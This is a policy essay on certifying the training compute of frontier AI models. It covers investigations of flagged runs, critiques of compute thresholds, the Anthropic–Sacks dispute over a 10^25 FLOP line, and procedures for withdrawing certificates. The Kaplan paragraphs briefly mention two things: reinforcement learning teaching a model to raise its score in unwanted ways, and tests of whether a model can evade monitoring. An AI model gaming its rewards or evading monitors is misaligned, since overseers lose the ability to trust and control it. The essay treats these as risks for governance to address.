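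With numbers like these, a flag justifies an investigation but not a penalty. The developer should immediately preserve all records of the run and have a chance to explain the result confidentially. The investigator then needs a different kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If a rerun failed, for example, the investigator could check the site's power readings for signs of extra computation, then interview the engineers separately. Interviews need no new technology, but well-prepared accomplices may lie convincingly.

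A developer may also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rule can make refusal itself an offence. Either approach is fair only if the rule distinguishes refusing to hand over a log from having lost one. Some cases will stay unresolved, and the authority can then leave the run uncertified, keep the model in a monitored data centre and watch the developer's next run more closely. An honest developer has a 2% chance of a false alarm on one run but, if the errors are independent, only a 0.04% chance of false alarms on two in a row.

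### Is total compute the right thing to certify?

Even a perfect certificate would do little good if it certified the wrong quantity. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds like those then in law were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Her main reason was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If governments use thresholds at all, Hooker recommended adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

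Evidence from 2026 strengthens this criticism. McCandlish said that many recent gains in ability had come from better algorithms rather than more compute, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could therefore miss capable models. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation.

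Defenders of a compute threshold can accept all of this and still want it as a first filter, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend, because developers can estimate compute before there is a finished model to test. A threshold also spares thousands of small developers any examination. Hooker's criticism is therefore much more damaging to a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe than to one that uses the threshold to choose which models to test. But the filter still misses dangerous models below the threshold, so governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve.

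Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories instead agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Kaplan explains that they would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Pre-training loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but not the gains from reinforcement learning that made o3 so much more capable than GPT-4o. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to raise its score in unwanted ways.

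Kaplan prefers a combination of capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside laboratories. Provenance certificates would still be useful in such a system, because a test result applies only to the weights the evaluator tested, and a few weeks of further reinforcement learning could make it obsolete. A certificate could link the result to a hash of those weights and record any later training. Ideally, it would record pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, because a single total hides the kind of training that is becoming more important.

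### Amodei, Sacks and the 10^25 line

In the United States, the dispute over thresholds is also about who would bear the burden of the rules. Anthropic supported the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

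A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates said this threshold would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

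On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out broader principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants development to slow down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the main proposals:

- Frontier companies would assess risks before training or internally using a new model, as well as before release.
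- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A company would have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
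- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers to caps on compute, and could block models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep competitors out. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the argument that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks also said that 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

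The fixed-cost argument is sound but incomplete. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million, and one of 10^27 costs $1.4 billion. If compliance cost $1 million per run, it would add 7% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.1% to that of the larger. The burden would also spread as computing got cheaper, which supports Sacks's "eventually".

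The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is weaker because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. The proposed threshold is a hundredth of 10^27 FLOP, but more than a tenth of the total for those models.

Whether small custom models would fall under such a rule depends on how the rule counts computation. A company could adapt Llama 3.1 405B with 10^21 FLOP for about $1,400. If the rule also counted the original training, the company's total would be far above 10^25 FLOP. A law can avoid this by counting only the computation the company adds, unless that addition is large. It can also reserve the heavier duties for large companies, as SB 53 does with its $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic's proposal is also for large developers, so its reach depends heavily on how it defines "large".

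Sacks has also questioned whether the evaluators would be independent. In September, Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quoted a post in which he said that METR, the research organisation that has assessed Anthropic, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Amodei's plan would allow government evaluators, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical account. A law could also bar evaluators with financial ties to a developer, as the January chip rule does for testing laboratories. Sacks's post added that the two leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. They could, but neither could be sure that the other was doing the same, or that a third company would not overtake them.

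Some critics would rely on liability instead. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that liability rises with the harm a product does, while an audit costs a start-up as much as a large company. Amodei wants both, and says that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Liability works less well for the worst cases, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

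Amodei may well be sincere. After an earlier attack by Sacks, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fears. But a sincere company can still write a rule that suits it, either by making the rule too weak or by burdening rivals. Congress should judge the threshold, the definition of a large developer and the independence of evaluators separately from anyone's motives. By 2 December, Congress had passed nothing, and the companies had only a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September.

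### Withdrawing a certificate

Some certificates will turn out to be wrong, so an authority needs a way to withdraw them. A compute rule could borrow the procedure in Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the bodies that certify certain high-risk AI systems suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. They must act proportionately, give reasons, and give the provider a chance to fix the problem by a deadline. The provider can also appeal.

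For training runs, the consequences should depend on what went wrong. The table gives one possible scheme.

| Problem | Who acts | Certified model | Models derived from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | Issuer | Receives a corrected certificate | Receive the corrected figures |
| Stolen signing key | Issuer or chip maker | Suspended unless an earlier log entry or other evidence supports the certificate | Same check |
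| False account of the training | Authority, after a hearing | Loses its certificate, and the developer faces penalties | Reassessed, without penalties for developers who did not know |
| Developer blocks a later inspection | Authority | Suspended until the inspection takes place | Allowed to continue for a limited time |
| Lower threshold or new counting rule | Legislature | Keeps its certificate, but may need another under the new rule | Same |

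In an emergency, one authority might suspend a certificate alone for, say, 14 days, after which a second authority would have to agree for the suspension to continue. A foreign government that disagreed with the outcome could still stop accepting the certificate in its own territory.

Derived models are the hardest case. Suppose a developer certifies a model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. If the rule counts both, the new model's total is 8 × 10^24, below a threshold of 10^25. Investigators then discover that the original run used 3 × 10^25. The new model's total is now 3.2 × 10^25, although the second company reported everything correctly. That company should meet the duties for a model of that size from then on, with time to prepare, but it should not be punished for the first developer's lie. Investigators can find such companies only if each certificate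 includes the hash of the parent model's certificate.

Withdrawing a certificate has little effect on copies of a model that are already on private computers. It works better at places that check certificates, such as cloud companies and app stores. They would have to require a valid certificate for every large model, because changing a single weight would get a model past a list of banned hashes. That requirement would again turn away honest developers who lack a certificate.
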